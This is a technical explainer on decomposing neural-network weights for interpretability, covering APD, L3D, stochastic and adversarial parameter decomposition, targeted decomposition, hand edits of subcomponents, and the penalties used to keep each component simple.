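APD keeps the central assumption of an SAE, that the best decomposition needs few active parts for each input. But APD's parts are pieces of the weights, and a part counts as active if removing it would change the output, whereas an SAE latent is active when the value it computes from the activation vector passes a threshold. Features don't have to be sparse under APD, as long as the network processes them with few components.

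Requiring components to add up to the original weights also changes some of the cases that are hard for SAEs. In the example with ten colors and ten shapes, L0 favors 100 latents for the combinations over 20 for the individual colors and shapes. If we split the weights into 100 combinations, ten of them have to share the weights for blue. A "blue square" component with a tenth of the weights for blue and a tenth of those for square can't replace the full weights for both.

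The three colors from the first SAE example show this more exactly. Their directions are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. Suppose a layer passes its input through unchanged, so its weight matrix is the identity. A transcoder can have one latent for each color, with only one active when a single color is present. To split the weights the same way, we need three matrices, each reading and writing one color's direction. Unscaled, they sum to 1.5 times the identity, so we have to scale each by two-thirds. The red matrix alone then returns only two-thirds of red. No other set of three matrices would work. The three directions sum to zero, so any matrix that maps green and blue to zero also maps red to zero.

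Braun and colleagues point out that for any layer that applies a linear map, a transcoder can keep adding narrower latents, while APD's losses are lowest when a single component holds the whole map. This removes one cause of feature splitting, but it also means that one could not tell from the components that the layer carries three colors. They accept this and regard a component as a step in the network's algorithm. They suggest defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

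### Testing APD on toy networks

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses features with a matrix W and recovers them with W's transpose and a ReLU. When one feature is present, the output depends almost entirely on that feature's column of W, so APD should find one component for each column. It did so for 5 features in 2 dimensions and for 40 features in 10, with average cosine similarities between components and columns of 0.998 and 0.996. Singular value decomposition could not have found these components, because it gives at most 2 in the smaller network and 10 in the larger.

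However, the components were too short, at 89% of the columns' length in the smaller network and 94% in the larger one. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features caused each component to learn small amounts of other mechanisms. Training on the smaller network was also brittle, and worked only after they changed how they calculated the attributions.

Another network had to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, each present 1% of the time with a value between −1 and 1. Its MLP had only 50 neurons, so Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation. They trained 130 components, because some always became inactive during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. Each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network did for that function.

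One test of whether the components were separate was to remove half of them at random. The output usually changed little as long as the components for the inputs that were present were kept, but the error rose sharply when those were removed too. Removing supposedly unrelated components sometimes also caused a large error, because some components helped compute a second function.

The choice of k affected this overlap. On average, one input was present and APD used 1.28 components. The spare capacity led it to spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced the spreading, but more components computed two functions in full. Choosing k well is difficult even here, where the researchers knew how many inputs were present.

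They then divided the 50 neurons between two layers and trained 200 components. APD again found components for individual functions, now covering both layers, but more components than before combined two functions. Restricting components to rank one in each matrix prevented them from combining functions and almost eliminated the spreading.

The least successful test used a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. It approximated four trigonometric functions, each with its own ten neurons and an input that switched it on. In the run they chose to show, each component mostly captured one function, but some weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes in APD's training settings produced very different results. Braun and colleagues suggest that APD may have struggled because the network had not been trained. But this was also the only network whose mechanisms they had built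 themselves, so its correct decomposition was the least open to doubt.

### What the compressed-computation test shows

The test with 100 functions seemed especially important because APD appeared to separate more computations than there were neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) argues that the network wasn't really performing more computations than it had neurons.

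A simple solution would compute 50 of the functions exactly, with one neuron each, and leave the other 50 uncomputed. When an input is present, this gives an average squared error of about 0.083. The trained network's error was about 0.06, which suggested that it computed all 100 functions with shared neurons.

The critique traces the improvement to the network's residual stream. The network places its 100 inputs along random directions in 1,000 dimensions and reads the outputs along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so a little of each input leaks into the other outputs. The MLP can therefore lower the error by correcting the leakage as well as by computing the ReLUs. As the researchers reduced the leakage, the advantage over the simple solution shrank, and it disappeared when they removed the leakage. The neurons' directions also lay mostly among the 50 that mattered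 most for the leakage.

Braun and colleagues called what this network does "compressed computation" because they couldn't establish that it was the same as computation in superposition. But they did treat the 100 functions as the known mechanisms that APD should recover, and the critique makes that hard to defend. If the network is partly correcting leakage instead of performing the intended task, the correct decomposition may not have one component for each function.

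The removal experiment still shows that most of the components have separate effects on this network's output. But finding one component for each input is weaker evidence than it seemed, because the input directions are nearly at right angles, so we could always divide the MLP's first matrix into one piece per input, regardless of what the neurons compute. Dividing the second matrix is harder, because it reads from neurons that many inputs share. The two-layer network has the same kind of residual stream and the same task, so the same doubt probably applies to it. The doubt doesn't affect the results on the toy model of superposition, but those results concern how a network stores features, and APD's most distinctive claim is about how networks compute.

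A later version of the network, trained without the leakage and to minimize the fourth power of the error, computes all 100 functions about equally well. It would be a better test of whether APD can separate computations that share neurons.

### Rebuilding gradients instead of weights

Chrisman and colleagues look for directions in parameter space without requiring them to add up to the weights. Their method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), assumes that if an input doesn't use some mechanism, small changes to that mechanism's weights won't affect the output. The gradient for that input should then have no component in the mechanism's direction.

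For each input, L3D compares the network's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. It calculates the gradient g of the difference between them with respect to the weights. It then rebuilds g from a few learned directions:

ĝ = (v₁ · g)u₁ + (v₂ · g)u₂ + …

The sum includes only the directions whose measurements vᵢ · g are largest in absolute value, and training reduces ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖. The method resembles a TopK SAE trained on gradients instead of activations. The directions uᵢ have low rank, which saves memory and reflects the expectation that a small circuit handles few features. The table shows the remaining error in several networks.

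| Network | Directions learned | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model of superposition, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| 10 inputs mixed into 10 outputs, through 5 dimensions | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of 5 inputs, 4 hidden layers of 10 neurons | 5 | 32% |
| One attention layer of a TinyStories language model | 100 | 40% |
| One block of the vision model MobileNetV3-small | 100 | 23% |

In the first three networks, each direction corresponded to one input, as intended. The error for the squares was high partly because Chrisman and colleagues kept the same sparsity setting throughout, which in this case allowed an average of only half a direction per input. When they moved the network's weights along one direction, the matching output changed a lot and the others barely changed. This is encouraging because the network is strongly nonlinear and L3D uses only gradients at the original weights.

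In the language model, one direction had its strongest effect after the word "Thank", where the next word is "you", and another after "Once upon". Chrisman and colleagues judged most of the 100 directions interpretable, but the examples they discuss are their favorites, and they did not compare their method with another. In the vision model, many directions were harder to interpret, and 40% were never active.

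L3D lacks the protection that APD gets from faithfulness. Nothing in its loss stops a larger set of directions from dividing one mechanism into narrower pieces, as a larger SAE can. It also doesn't determine how much of the existing weights belongs to each mechanism. A direction and its opposite are equivalent, so L3D can show how to strengthen or weaken a computation, but not how the network would behave without it. L3D's training also never tests a direction by changing the weights, whereas APD runs the network with the selected components and checks the output.

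Both methods use gradients to decide which parts an input uses, and Chrisman and colleagues warn that gradients may describe some mechanisms poorly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists this reliance on gradients among the main obstacles to using APD in practice. The other main obstacles are that k must be chosen in advance, that APD works only for a narrow range of settings, and that every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The paper's replacement for APD uses rank-one subcomponents of single matrices and learns to predict how far each one can be removed on a given input.

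## When a part of the weights counts as unused

A sparse decomposition of the weights needs a way to tell which parts a network uses on a given input. APD is supposed to find parts that we can remove in any combination on inputs that don't use them, but its training only tests removing all the unused parts at once.

There are three ways to test whether a set of parts is unused, and in principle each is stricter than the one before:

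- Joint removal takes away all the unused parts together.
- Random removal multiplies each unused part by its own random number between 0 and 1, so some nearly vanish and others stay almost whole.
- Worst-case removal chooses those numbers to change the output as much as possible.

Each test leaves the used parts fully in place. The unused parts pass if the output stays about the same.

### Two parts that cancel

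Suppose part A raises one token's score by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so they count as unused under a test that removes them together. But removing A alone lowers the score by 5. If we multiply each part by its own random number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the squared error averages about 4.2 and can reach 25.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses a pair like this to explain why joint removal is too weak a test. It counts both parts as used on that input. This is sensible, because a researcher who thought neither part mattered might remove only one of them and change the output.

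### One component for every input

A decomposition can also pass the joint removal test when it has nothing to do with the network. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine making a separate component for each training input, so that the network gives the right output on that input with only that component. Each component counts as used on its own input and unused on all others. A last component, unused on every input, makes the sum equal the original weights, as in the earlier example with one expert network for each task.

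This decomposition reproduces every training output exactly with one active component per input, but it is only a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that someone could build it without looking inside the network, and that it would fail on new inputs.

A network with a single weight shows how the stricter tests exclude the lookup table. Suppose the network multiplies its input by 2 and has three training inputs. The lookup table has three components equal to 2 and a fourth equal to −4. On the first input, only the first component counts as used, so we may keep or remove any of the others.

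| Components kept on the first input | Total weight |
|---|---|
| First | 2 |
| First and second | 4 |
| First, second and third | 6 |
| First and last | −2 |
| All four | 2 |

With random removal, the total weight still averages 2, but its standard deviation is about 1.4, so a typical run is badly wrong. In the worst case, the total is off by 4. The correct decomposition has one component, equal to 2, that the network uses on every input.

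Bushnaq and colleagues describe a subtler case in the web version of their paper. A mechanism that needs two parts could be split into many narrow ones, each matching a different activation vector, with only one counted as used at a time, as when an SAE tiles a circle with latents. Suppose a layer passes a two-dimensional vector through unchanged, and we split its weights into six pieces that read and write directions 30 degrees apart. Each piece gives the correct output for vectors along its own direction. But with all six on, the output is three times too long, and with only some of them on, it usually points the wrong way as well.

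If a decomposition passes the stricter tests, we can also combine its explanations of different inputs. Suppose one set of parts explains the first input and another set explains the second. On the first input, any part that appears only in the second set counts as unused, so keeping it or removing it should not change the output. The same holds in reverse, so a network made of both sets should give about the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then explain single inputs and merge the results into an account of a narrow behavior, such as closing brackets. With the lookup table, merging the explanations of two inputs gives a total weight of 4, which is wrong for both.

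### Rank-one pieces and learned importance

In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues turned random removal into a training method called stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD). It splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents, with read directions vᵢ and write directions uᵢ:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but a subcomponent needs only 3,840 numbers to describe its two directions, so SPD uses far less memory than APD. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

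For each input, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that we have to keep the subcomponent, and 0 means that we may remove it wholly or partly. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and calculates a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0.3, it falls somewhere between 0.3 and 1. SPD multiplies each subcomponent by its mask, adds the results to get a new matrix W′, and runs the network with it:

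loss = faithfulness + β₁ D(f(x, W′), f(x, W)) + β₂(g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + …)

The faithfulness term works as in APD, and D again measures how far the output has moved. SPD adds a version of the middle term that replaces only one matrix at a time and is less noisy.

Measuring every subcomponent's importance directly would take far too many runs, so SPD trains small networks to predict it. Each one receives how strongly the activation vector points along its subcomponent's read direction and outputs the predicted importance, g. If g is too low, some masks change the original network's output by removing weights it needs, while a g that is too high increases the last term of the loss. SPD therefore doesn't need APD's preset k or its gradient estimates.

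The last term resembles an SAE's sparsity penalty, but splitting affects it differently. With a squared penalty, replacing an SAE latent of strength 1 with two copies of strength ½ would lower the penalty from 1 to 0.5, so SAE designers avoid exponents above 1. If we split a subcomponent in half, the network still needs both halves, so each has an importance near 1 and the term doubles.

SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in the trained toy networks from the APD experiments and in two harder ones. However, the correct decomposition is in doubt for one of these networks, the one with 100 functions and 50 neurons.

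### Random removal in small transformers

Christensen and Smith extended SPD to transformers in November 2025. They first had to let its importance predictions depend on other tokens, so they added a small attention network. A predictor that processes one token at a time could give both uses of "bank" in "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager" the same importance, even though the second matters more for what follows.

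The first test used a two-layer transformer with a known task. A special token appears once at a random place in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token that followed it the first time. The model first marks that token as following the special one. Then, at the final position, it finds the marked token and copies its identity.

SPD found this circuit. Five of the six attention matrices needed only one subcomponent each. The sixth, which carries the copied token's identity, had 11, with about five active at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The decomposed model's output was almost exactly right, but even in this tiny model, the internal computation matched the original less closely. The attention pattern in the first layer had a KL divergence of 0.385 from the original.

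Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most subcomponents aren't needed to explain the model's behavior, and training can use them to build a new circuit that gives the right answer. To discourage this, they replaced only a random subset of the layers at each step, so that the subcomponents also had to work with the original weights in the other layers.

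The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. A few in the first MLP were active only on one athlete's name. Suppressing their directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed only the association from name to sport.

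### Removals chosen to do damage

When there are many unused parts, removing them at random can fail to reveal that the output breaks when they are all removed together. Suppose 100 of them each add 1 to some quantity, and the output is right as long as the total is at least 30. Random masks give a total close to 50, with a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the total will almost never fall below 30. Removing all 100 parts together would reveal the problem immediately.

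Bushnaq and colleagues found a problem of this kind when they moved from toy networks to language models. When they trained with random masks alone, they could find masks for the unused subcomponents that made the output worse than random guessing. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds worst-case removal to the training loss.

The mask formula stays the same, but an optimizer now chooses the values of r by gradient ascent. It calculates how the output error changes with each r, then adjusts the values to increase the error while keeping them between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, ordinary training changes the subcomponents and importances to reduce the error. Optimizing r from scratch on every batch would take too long, so VPD carries over the values from the previous batch and updates them three times.

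VPD gives equal weight to the errors from random and worst-case masks. Random masks keep training from stalling early and from neglecting typical cases in favor of extreme ones. VPD also penalizes subcomponents that the network uses often, to keep each one simple. The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents counts as unused on every input, so the masks can remove it too.

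An otherwise identical run without the worst-case masks performed much worse when r was small, that is, when nearly all of the unused weights were missing. We would expect random masks to provide little training for this case. Christensen and Smith had trained on it directly by also setting every mask equal to its importance. Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this because a decomposition can score almost perfectly on such a test without capturing more of the model's computation, much as the lookup table does.

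The risk is greater because VPD's importance network is very powerful. It is an eight-layer transformer that reads activations from every decomposed matrix at once. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model it helps to explain. It can also use tokens that come later in the text. This is reasonable, because we can't tell whether a part is removable at one token without checking whether later predictions depend on it. But it means that which parts count as used can depend on information the language model doesn't have at that token.

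### Harmless interference that lines up

Requiring unused parts to pass worst-case removal completely would be too strict. In theoretical designs that pack more circuits than neurons into a network, each inactive circuit still adds a little noise to the output. The noise from different circuits mostly cancels, so we would like to count these circuits as unused. But an optimizer could remove only the circuits that push the output down, and the remaining noise would then add up instead of canceling.

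Suppose there are 100 inactive circuits, half raising the output by 0.1 and half lowering it by 0.1. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, while the worst masks change it by 5. If there are instead 10,000 circuits, half raising the output by 0.01 and half lowering it by 0.01, random masks still change it by about 0.3, but the worst masks change it by 50.

To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate VPD with one set of masks for all the texts in a batch. The circuits that push the output up and down may be quite different on a second input, in which case removing the same 50 of the 100 circuits would typically change the output by only about 0.7. A shared mask does serious damage only if the decomposition has a flaw that affects many inputs.

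They also suggest basing the required robustness on the removals a researcher might actually make. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the same subcomponents on every input. Those removals are very unlikely to line up with the noise on an unrelated text, and if they did, only that text would be affected. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that the inactive circuits are slightly involved in the computation, so an explanation that leaves them out is mostly but not completely faithful.

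### What VPD recovers from a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still live at the end of training. On average, the model used 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position in the text. The table shows how well the model predicted text under different masks, without the remainder that the subcomponents don't cover.

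| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Used ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

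The last column shows how far through its original training the model was when it had the same loss. Even a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute, because the loss falls very slowly near the end of training.

The loss of 2.72 comes from a run with nothing removed, so it shows only that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. The other rows test whether the subcomponents counted as unused really are unused. With only the used subcomponents, the model performs about as well as it did 12% of the way through training, and the probability it gives the correct next token is typically about a fifth lower. This is a substantial drop in performance, although Bushnaq and colleagues report that its text usually still resembles the original model's.

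Removing all the unused subcomponents also does more damage than scaling them randomly, which leaves them at about half strength on average. As a group, they therefore seem to contribute to the model's performance.

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these results with an SAE that recovered 10% of the compute when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. They warn that the percentages may not be comparable across models. A small model and GPT-4 could be at very different points on their training curves, so the comparison is weak evidence of which decomposition is better.

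Worst-case removal reveals problems more clearly. This table shows the KL divergence from the original model after the optimizer has spent different amounts of time searching for damaging masks.

| Optimization steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore far worse than a uniform guess, even though every subcomponent counted as used is still fully in place.

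We can fairly claim that about 2% of the live subcomponents reproduce much of the model's behavior at each position, and that random or weakly optimized removals of the others do moderate damage. This doesn't show that the others are unused in the strictest sense, or that explanations of single inputs will combine reliably across the whole dataset, and Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure about this themselves. The result at 320 steps doesn't prove that the decomposition is wrong, because harmless interference could account for some of the divergence. Nobody knows how much divergence a correct decomposition of this model would show, though Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a decomposition could be much more robust.

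The choice of test can also change the explanation of a single prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that the model needs to predict ">" after "< u , v". When they selected subcomponents by joint removal, 14 were enough to predict the bracket, but the prediction failed completely under worst-case removal. When they used worst-case removal to select subcomponents for the similar prediction after "< u", 162 remained. The set of 14 left out much of what the prediction depends on, but it did identify important steps, since removing two of its subcomponents from the original model lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.046.

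### Decomposing only the inputs of interest

VPD takes a lot of compute, and 67 million parameters is small for a language model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reduces the compute needed by decomposing only the parts that a model uses on chosen inputs, such as code in one programming language.

Running an ordinary decomposition on just those inputs, as Christensen and Smith did, doesn't constrain the subcomponents enough. Activation vectors from a few sentences cover only a small part of activation space, so a subcomponent's read direction can be right within that part and arbitrary outside it. Removing the subcomponent could then have unpredictable effects on other text.

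Targeted decomposition trains on two streams of text, the chosen inputs and ordinary text. Each matrix also has a catch-all component, equal to the original matrix minus its subcomponents. On the chosen inputs, training removes enough of this component to damage the output, so the subcomponents have to produce the output without it. On ordinary text, the catch-all component stays on. The importance penalty applies to the subcomponents on both streams but not to the catch-all component, so anything the model uses only on ordinary text moves into the catch-all component.

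On the toy network with 100 functions, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose three functions and recovered exactly three components, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. They then applied the method to the language model from the VPD experiments, using two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers almost always complete with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different random seeds produced very similar subcomponents. Decomposing both prompts together gave 77 subcomponents, 69 of which closely matched those from decomposing them separately.

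A broader test used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method found 1,638 subcomponents and took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original model of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on everything else. On English, it tended to predict "the" over and over.

The model also uses many of these 1,638 subcomponents on other text, so not all of them are specific to CSS. Vigouroux and Sharkey found some specific ones by looking for those that were often active on CSS but rarely elsewhere. One handled indentation in CSS but not in Python, and removing it harmed the model only on CSS.

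They also point out a problem that no decomposition of this kind has solved. Networks sometimes have several mechanisms for the same task. Suppose A and B each produce the right output alone, and the output is the same when both are on. If we count A as used and B as unused, we can remove any amount of B without affecting the output, because A stays in place. This description passes even the worst-case removal test, and it has a lower importance penalty than one that counts both as used. But it leaves out a mechanism that the network has and may be using. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that the problem is worse in targeted decomposition, where the catch-all component can absorb the missing mechanism.

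### Editing a model by hand

If a subcomponent does what it appears to do, we should be able to change the model's behavior by editing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with a subcomponent in the third layer of their model that was active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons in ordinary text. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o".

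They compared this edit with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard way to change a model's behavior by training a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit, both near emoticons and in other text. One trained on ten examples did better near emoticons but worse elsewhere. The LoRA method also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find training examples. They conclude that manual edits may be useful when labeled examples are hard to find, and acknowledge that they picked a task that seemed likely to work.

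Vigouroux and Sharkey edited a larger model, with 12 layers and 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. Their targeted decomposition on the two Python prompts found 248 subcomponents, some active on only one of the two. Removing these erased the "np" or "pd" completion, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they ran the decomposition on the prompts without ordinary text, removing any subcomponent they found had large side effects.

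They then swapped the write directions of matching "np" and "pd" subcomponents, adjusting their lengths but leaving the read directions unchanged. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. On most other text, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1.

The swap is stronger evidence than another removal test would be, because training never rewards a subcomponent for working with a different write direction. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only two pairs of subcomponents, so they didn't get this result by searching through many failures. But the tests used short, memorized phrases with a single correct next token. They expect removing a model's broader knowledge of the world to be harder, both in choosing the right inputs and in designing the edits.

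## What makes a single weight component simple

Besides sparsity, weight decomposition needs a rule that keeps each component simple. Without one, the whole network could be a single component that counts as used on every input. That component would equal the original weights, L0 would be 1, and even worst-case removal couldn't change the output because there would be no unused parts to remove. SAEs don't have this loophole because a latent is always one direction with one strength.

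### Low rank

Rank is one measure of simplicity. APD penalizes higher rank, and VPD limits each subcomponent to rank one. Both approaches discourage treating the whole network as one component.

A rank-one matrix can still do several unrelated things. Suppose circuit A reads the first entry of an activation vector, circuit B reads the second, and both write along the same direction u. Their matrices are u(1, 0) and u(0, 1), which add up to u(1, 1), another rank-one matrix. If the two entries are never nonzero on the same input, the sum gives the same output as whichever circuit the input needs. Splitting it doesn't lower L0, because only one part is in use at a time either way.

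*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes a network where many circuits overlap like this, assuming that each input needs exactly one circuit. The neurons in each layer are divided into blocks, and each circuit uses a different pair of blocks, though a single block can belong to many circuits. The data starts in one block of the pair. In the next layer, a large negative offset silences every block except the other one in the pair, so the data moves there. The following layer moves it back in the same way. Each move applies one layer of the circuit.

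Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a version with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons. Groups of eight circuits share the same source or target neurons, and the eight rank-one matrices in a group add up to a single rank-one matrix. We can therefore describe the circuits with either 64 matrices or eight, and either way only one matrix is in use at a time. VPD's importance penalty is the same for both descriptions, although each of the eight matrices combines eight circuits.

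They saw signs of a similar problem in some of their decompositions. A few subcomponents seemed to contribute to two unrelated computations, one when the activation vector pointed strongly along the read direction and the other when it pointed strongly the opposite way. For example, a subcomponent with read direction (1, −1) has an inner product of 3 with the vector (3, 0) and −3 with (0, 3). We could split it into two parts with read directions (1, 0) and (0, −1), each used on only one kind of input. An SAE would already use a separate latent for each sign.

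Rank can also make a simple computation look complicated. A layer that copies a 768-entry vector has rank 768, the highest possible, even though "copy the input" describes it completely.

### How often a part is used

VPD therefore adds a penalty on subcomponents that the network uses often. If a batch has N token positions and a subcomponent is in use at K of them, the penalty is

frequency penalty = (1/N) × sum of K log₂(1 + K) over all subcomponents

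The logarithm comes from an argument about precision. Suppose we store each number in a subcomponent using b bits. Rounding then changes the subcomponent by an amount δ that is roughly proportional to 2⁻ᵇ. Assume that this has no effect at positions that don't use the subcomponent, and adds an error of about aδⁿ at each position that does, for some constant a and whole number n. To keep the total error below a limit ε, we need

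K × aδⁿ < ε

Substituting for δ and taking logarithms gives

b > (1/n) log₂ K + constant

If n is 2, for example, doubling the number of uses adds half a bit to the precision required. Suppose the explanation of each position includes a full description of the parts it uses. Over K uses, the required precision then totals (1/n)K log₂ K plus a constant times K. The ordinary importance penalty already covers the second term, and the first has the same form as the frequency penalty.

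Compare one part used on half of the N positions with two parts that are each used on a different quarter. Before dividing by N, and leaving out the small effect of the 1 inside the logarithm, the penalties are

one part: (N/2) log₂(N/2)

two parts: 2 × (N/4) log₂(N/4) = (N/2) log₂(N/2) − N/2

Splitting keeps the total number of uses the same but lowers the penalty by N/2. In the ping pong network, if all 64 circuits are equally common, separating them lowers the penalty by 3N.

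The incentive to split is fairly weak at the settings Bushnaq and colleagues used for their language model, where a batch had 32,768 positions and the frequency penalty had half the weight of the importance penalty. For a part used on half the positions, the two penalties total about 8 per use before the split and 7.5 after it. Splitting also increases the total number of uses if the two circuits are sometimes used at the same position. In this example, splitting lowers the combined penalty only if less than about 11% of one circuit's uses overlap with the other's.

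The precision argument also depends on describing a part again every time the network uses it. If we described each part only once, as Ayonrinde and colleagues did with the SAE decoder, each number in the single part would need about (1/n) log₂(N/2) bits, while the matching numbers in the two parts would need (2/n) log₂(N/4) in total. The single part would then take fewer bits whenever N is more than 8. The frequency penalty therefore makes sense for finding a short explanation of one input at a time, but it doesn't give the shortest description of the whole dataset.

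The argument relies on strong assumptions, including that the same rounding error does about equal damage for every subcomponent at every position that uses that subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by experiment and aren't confident that it's the best choice. They also found that setting the penalty too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents with more unrelated roles, which gives the formula some support.

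The penalty rewards dividing one general mechanism into narrow copies as well as separating two circuits, because the network uses each narrow copy less often, as with the earlier lookup table. Only the removal tests rule the copies out, so the penalty's safety depends on how strict those tests are. VPD's language-model decomposition doesn't fully pass them.

### Grouping subcomponents by counting bits

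A mechanism can involve several weight matrices, but a VPD subcomponent lies in only one. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore sort subcomponents into groups, each of which is a candidate for a full parameter component. They look for the grouping with the lowest cost, using a formula much like APD's bit count:

cost = s₁(log₂ k + αr₁) + s₂(log₂ k + αr₂) + …

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions that use group i, and rᵢ is the group's total rank. A group counts as used at a position if any of its subcomponents is used there. The formula combines the description lengths for two kinds of reader. One already has the full list of groups and needs to know only which are in use, which takes log₂ k bits for each group in use. The other sees the explanation of a single position and needs the matrices themselves, which take longer to describe as the rank rises.

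The number α sets how much the second reader's needs count. As in APD, setting α to zero merges everything into one component, while at very high values subcomponents stay together only if the network nearly always uses them together.

Suppose two rank-one subcomponents are each used s times, and a fraction co of the positions that use one also use the other. Separately, they cost

2s(log₂ k + α)

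A merged group has a rank of two and is in use wherever either part is, which is (2 − co)s positions. If k is large enough that losing one group barely changes log₂ k, it costs

(2 − co)s(log₂ k + 2α)

Merging is cheaper when

α < co/(1 − co) × (log₂ k)/2

This matches the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues give. But their printed formula for the penalty on a merge counts only positions that use both parts. Taken literally, it would favor merging every pair like this one for any value of α, so the threshold must come from counting positions that use either part.

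The table shows how much overlap is needed to justify a merge when there are 10,000 groups.

| α | Overlap needed to merge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 6.6 | 50% |
| 60 | 90% |
| 660 | 99% |

Choosing α therefore means deciding how often two subcomponents must be used together to count as one mechanism. The condition is different when one subcomponent is used more often than the other. If the network uses a general subcomponent on 30% of inputs and a specific one on 10%, always together with the general one, then merging them is favored whenever α is below about 6.6. After merging, the specific feature has no separate component.

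Setting α to the actual number of bits in a subcomponent would leave most subcomponents ungrouped. Even at one bit for each of the 3,840 numbers in a rank-one piece of an MLP matrix, α would be 3,840, and two such pieces would need an overlap of about 99.8% to merge. In practice, α is a preference that the researcher sets by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't test a range of values carefully, which they considered a low priority because the individual subcomponents were already fairly interpretable and they rarely used the groups in their analyses.

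An older paper, *Clustering Words with the MDL Principle*, makes a similar choice. It groups nouns by the verbs they appear with, and describes its formula for the length of a model as subjective. The choice of formula makes no difference there, because the length is the same for every model it compares. The value of α, however, can change which grouping has the lowest cost.

The grouping method also simplifies its rank calculation by assuming that a merged group's rank is the sum of its parts' ranks, although the true rank can be lower. This assumption happens to help in the ping pong case. With true ranks, eight matrices that add up to one rank-one matrix would have a rank of one after merging, and naming one of eight groups would take 3 bits instead of the 6 needed for one of 64. The formula would then merge the circuits that the frequency penalty had separated.

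To search for a good grouping, Bushnaq and colleagues start with every subcomponent in its own group and merge two groups at a time. They choose each merge at random, strongly favoring the few that score best, because always taking the best-scoring merge could lead to a poor result overall. They continue until one group remains, then go back to the point where further merging began to worsen the score.

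One weakness is that the method only compares which subcomponents are in use at the same position. Attention often connects two positions, with some weights acting at the earlier token and others at the later one. Two subcomponents could always work together without ever being in use at the same position, and the method would have no basis for grouping them.

Another problem is that the method groups subcomponents only after training, which tests them separately. Two parts that cancel, like the earlier pair, therefore both count as used. If they formed a single component, we could only remove them together, and the component would count as unused. Training may therefore be stricter than it needs to be. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters in practice, but they suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training.

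### Short lists of weights and simple computations

All three measures describe the weights that a network uses, but two networks can use equally simple weights and still differ in how hard their computations are to follow. Suppose the first matrix of an MLP has two rank-one subcomponents, A and B, which measure a and b on some input. In one network, A adds a to neurons 1 and 2, while B adds b to neuron 1 and subtracts it from neuron 2. The neurons compute

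ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a − b)

In a second network, A still writes to neurons 1 and 2, but B writes to neurons 3 and 4 instead. The neurons compute

ReLU(a), ReLU(a), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b)

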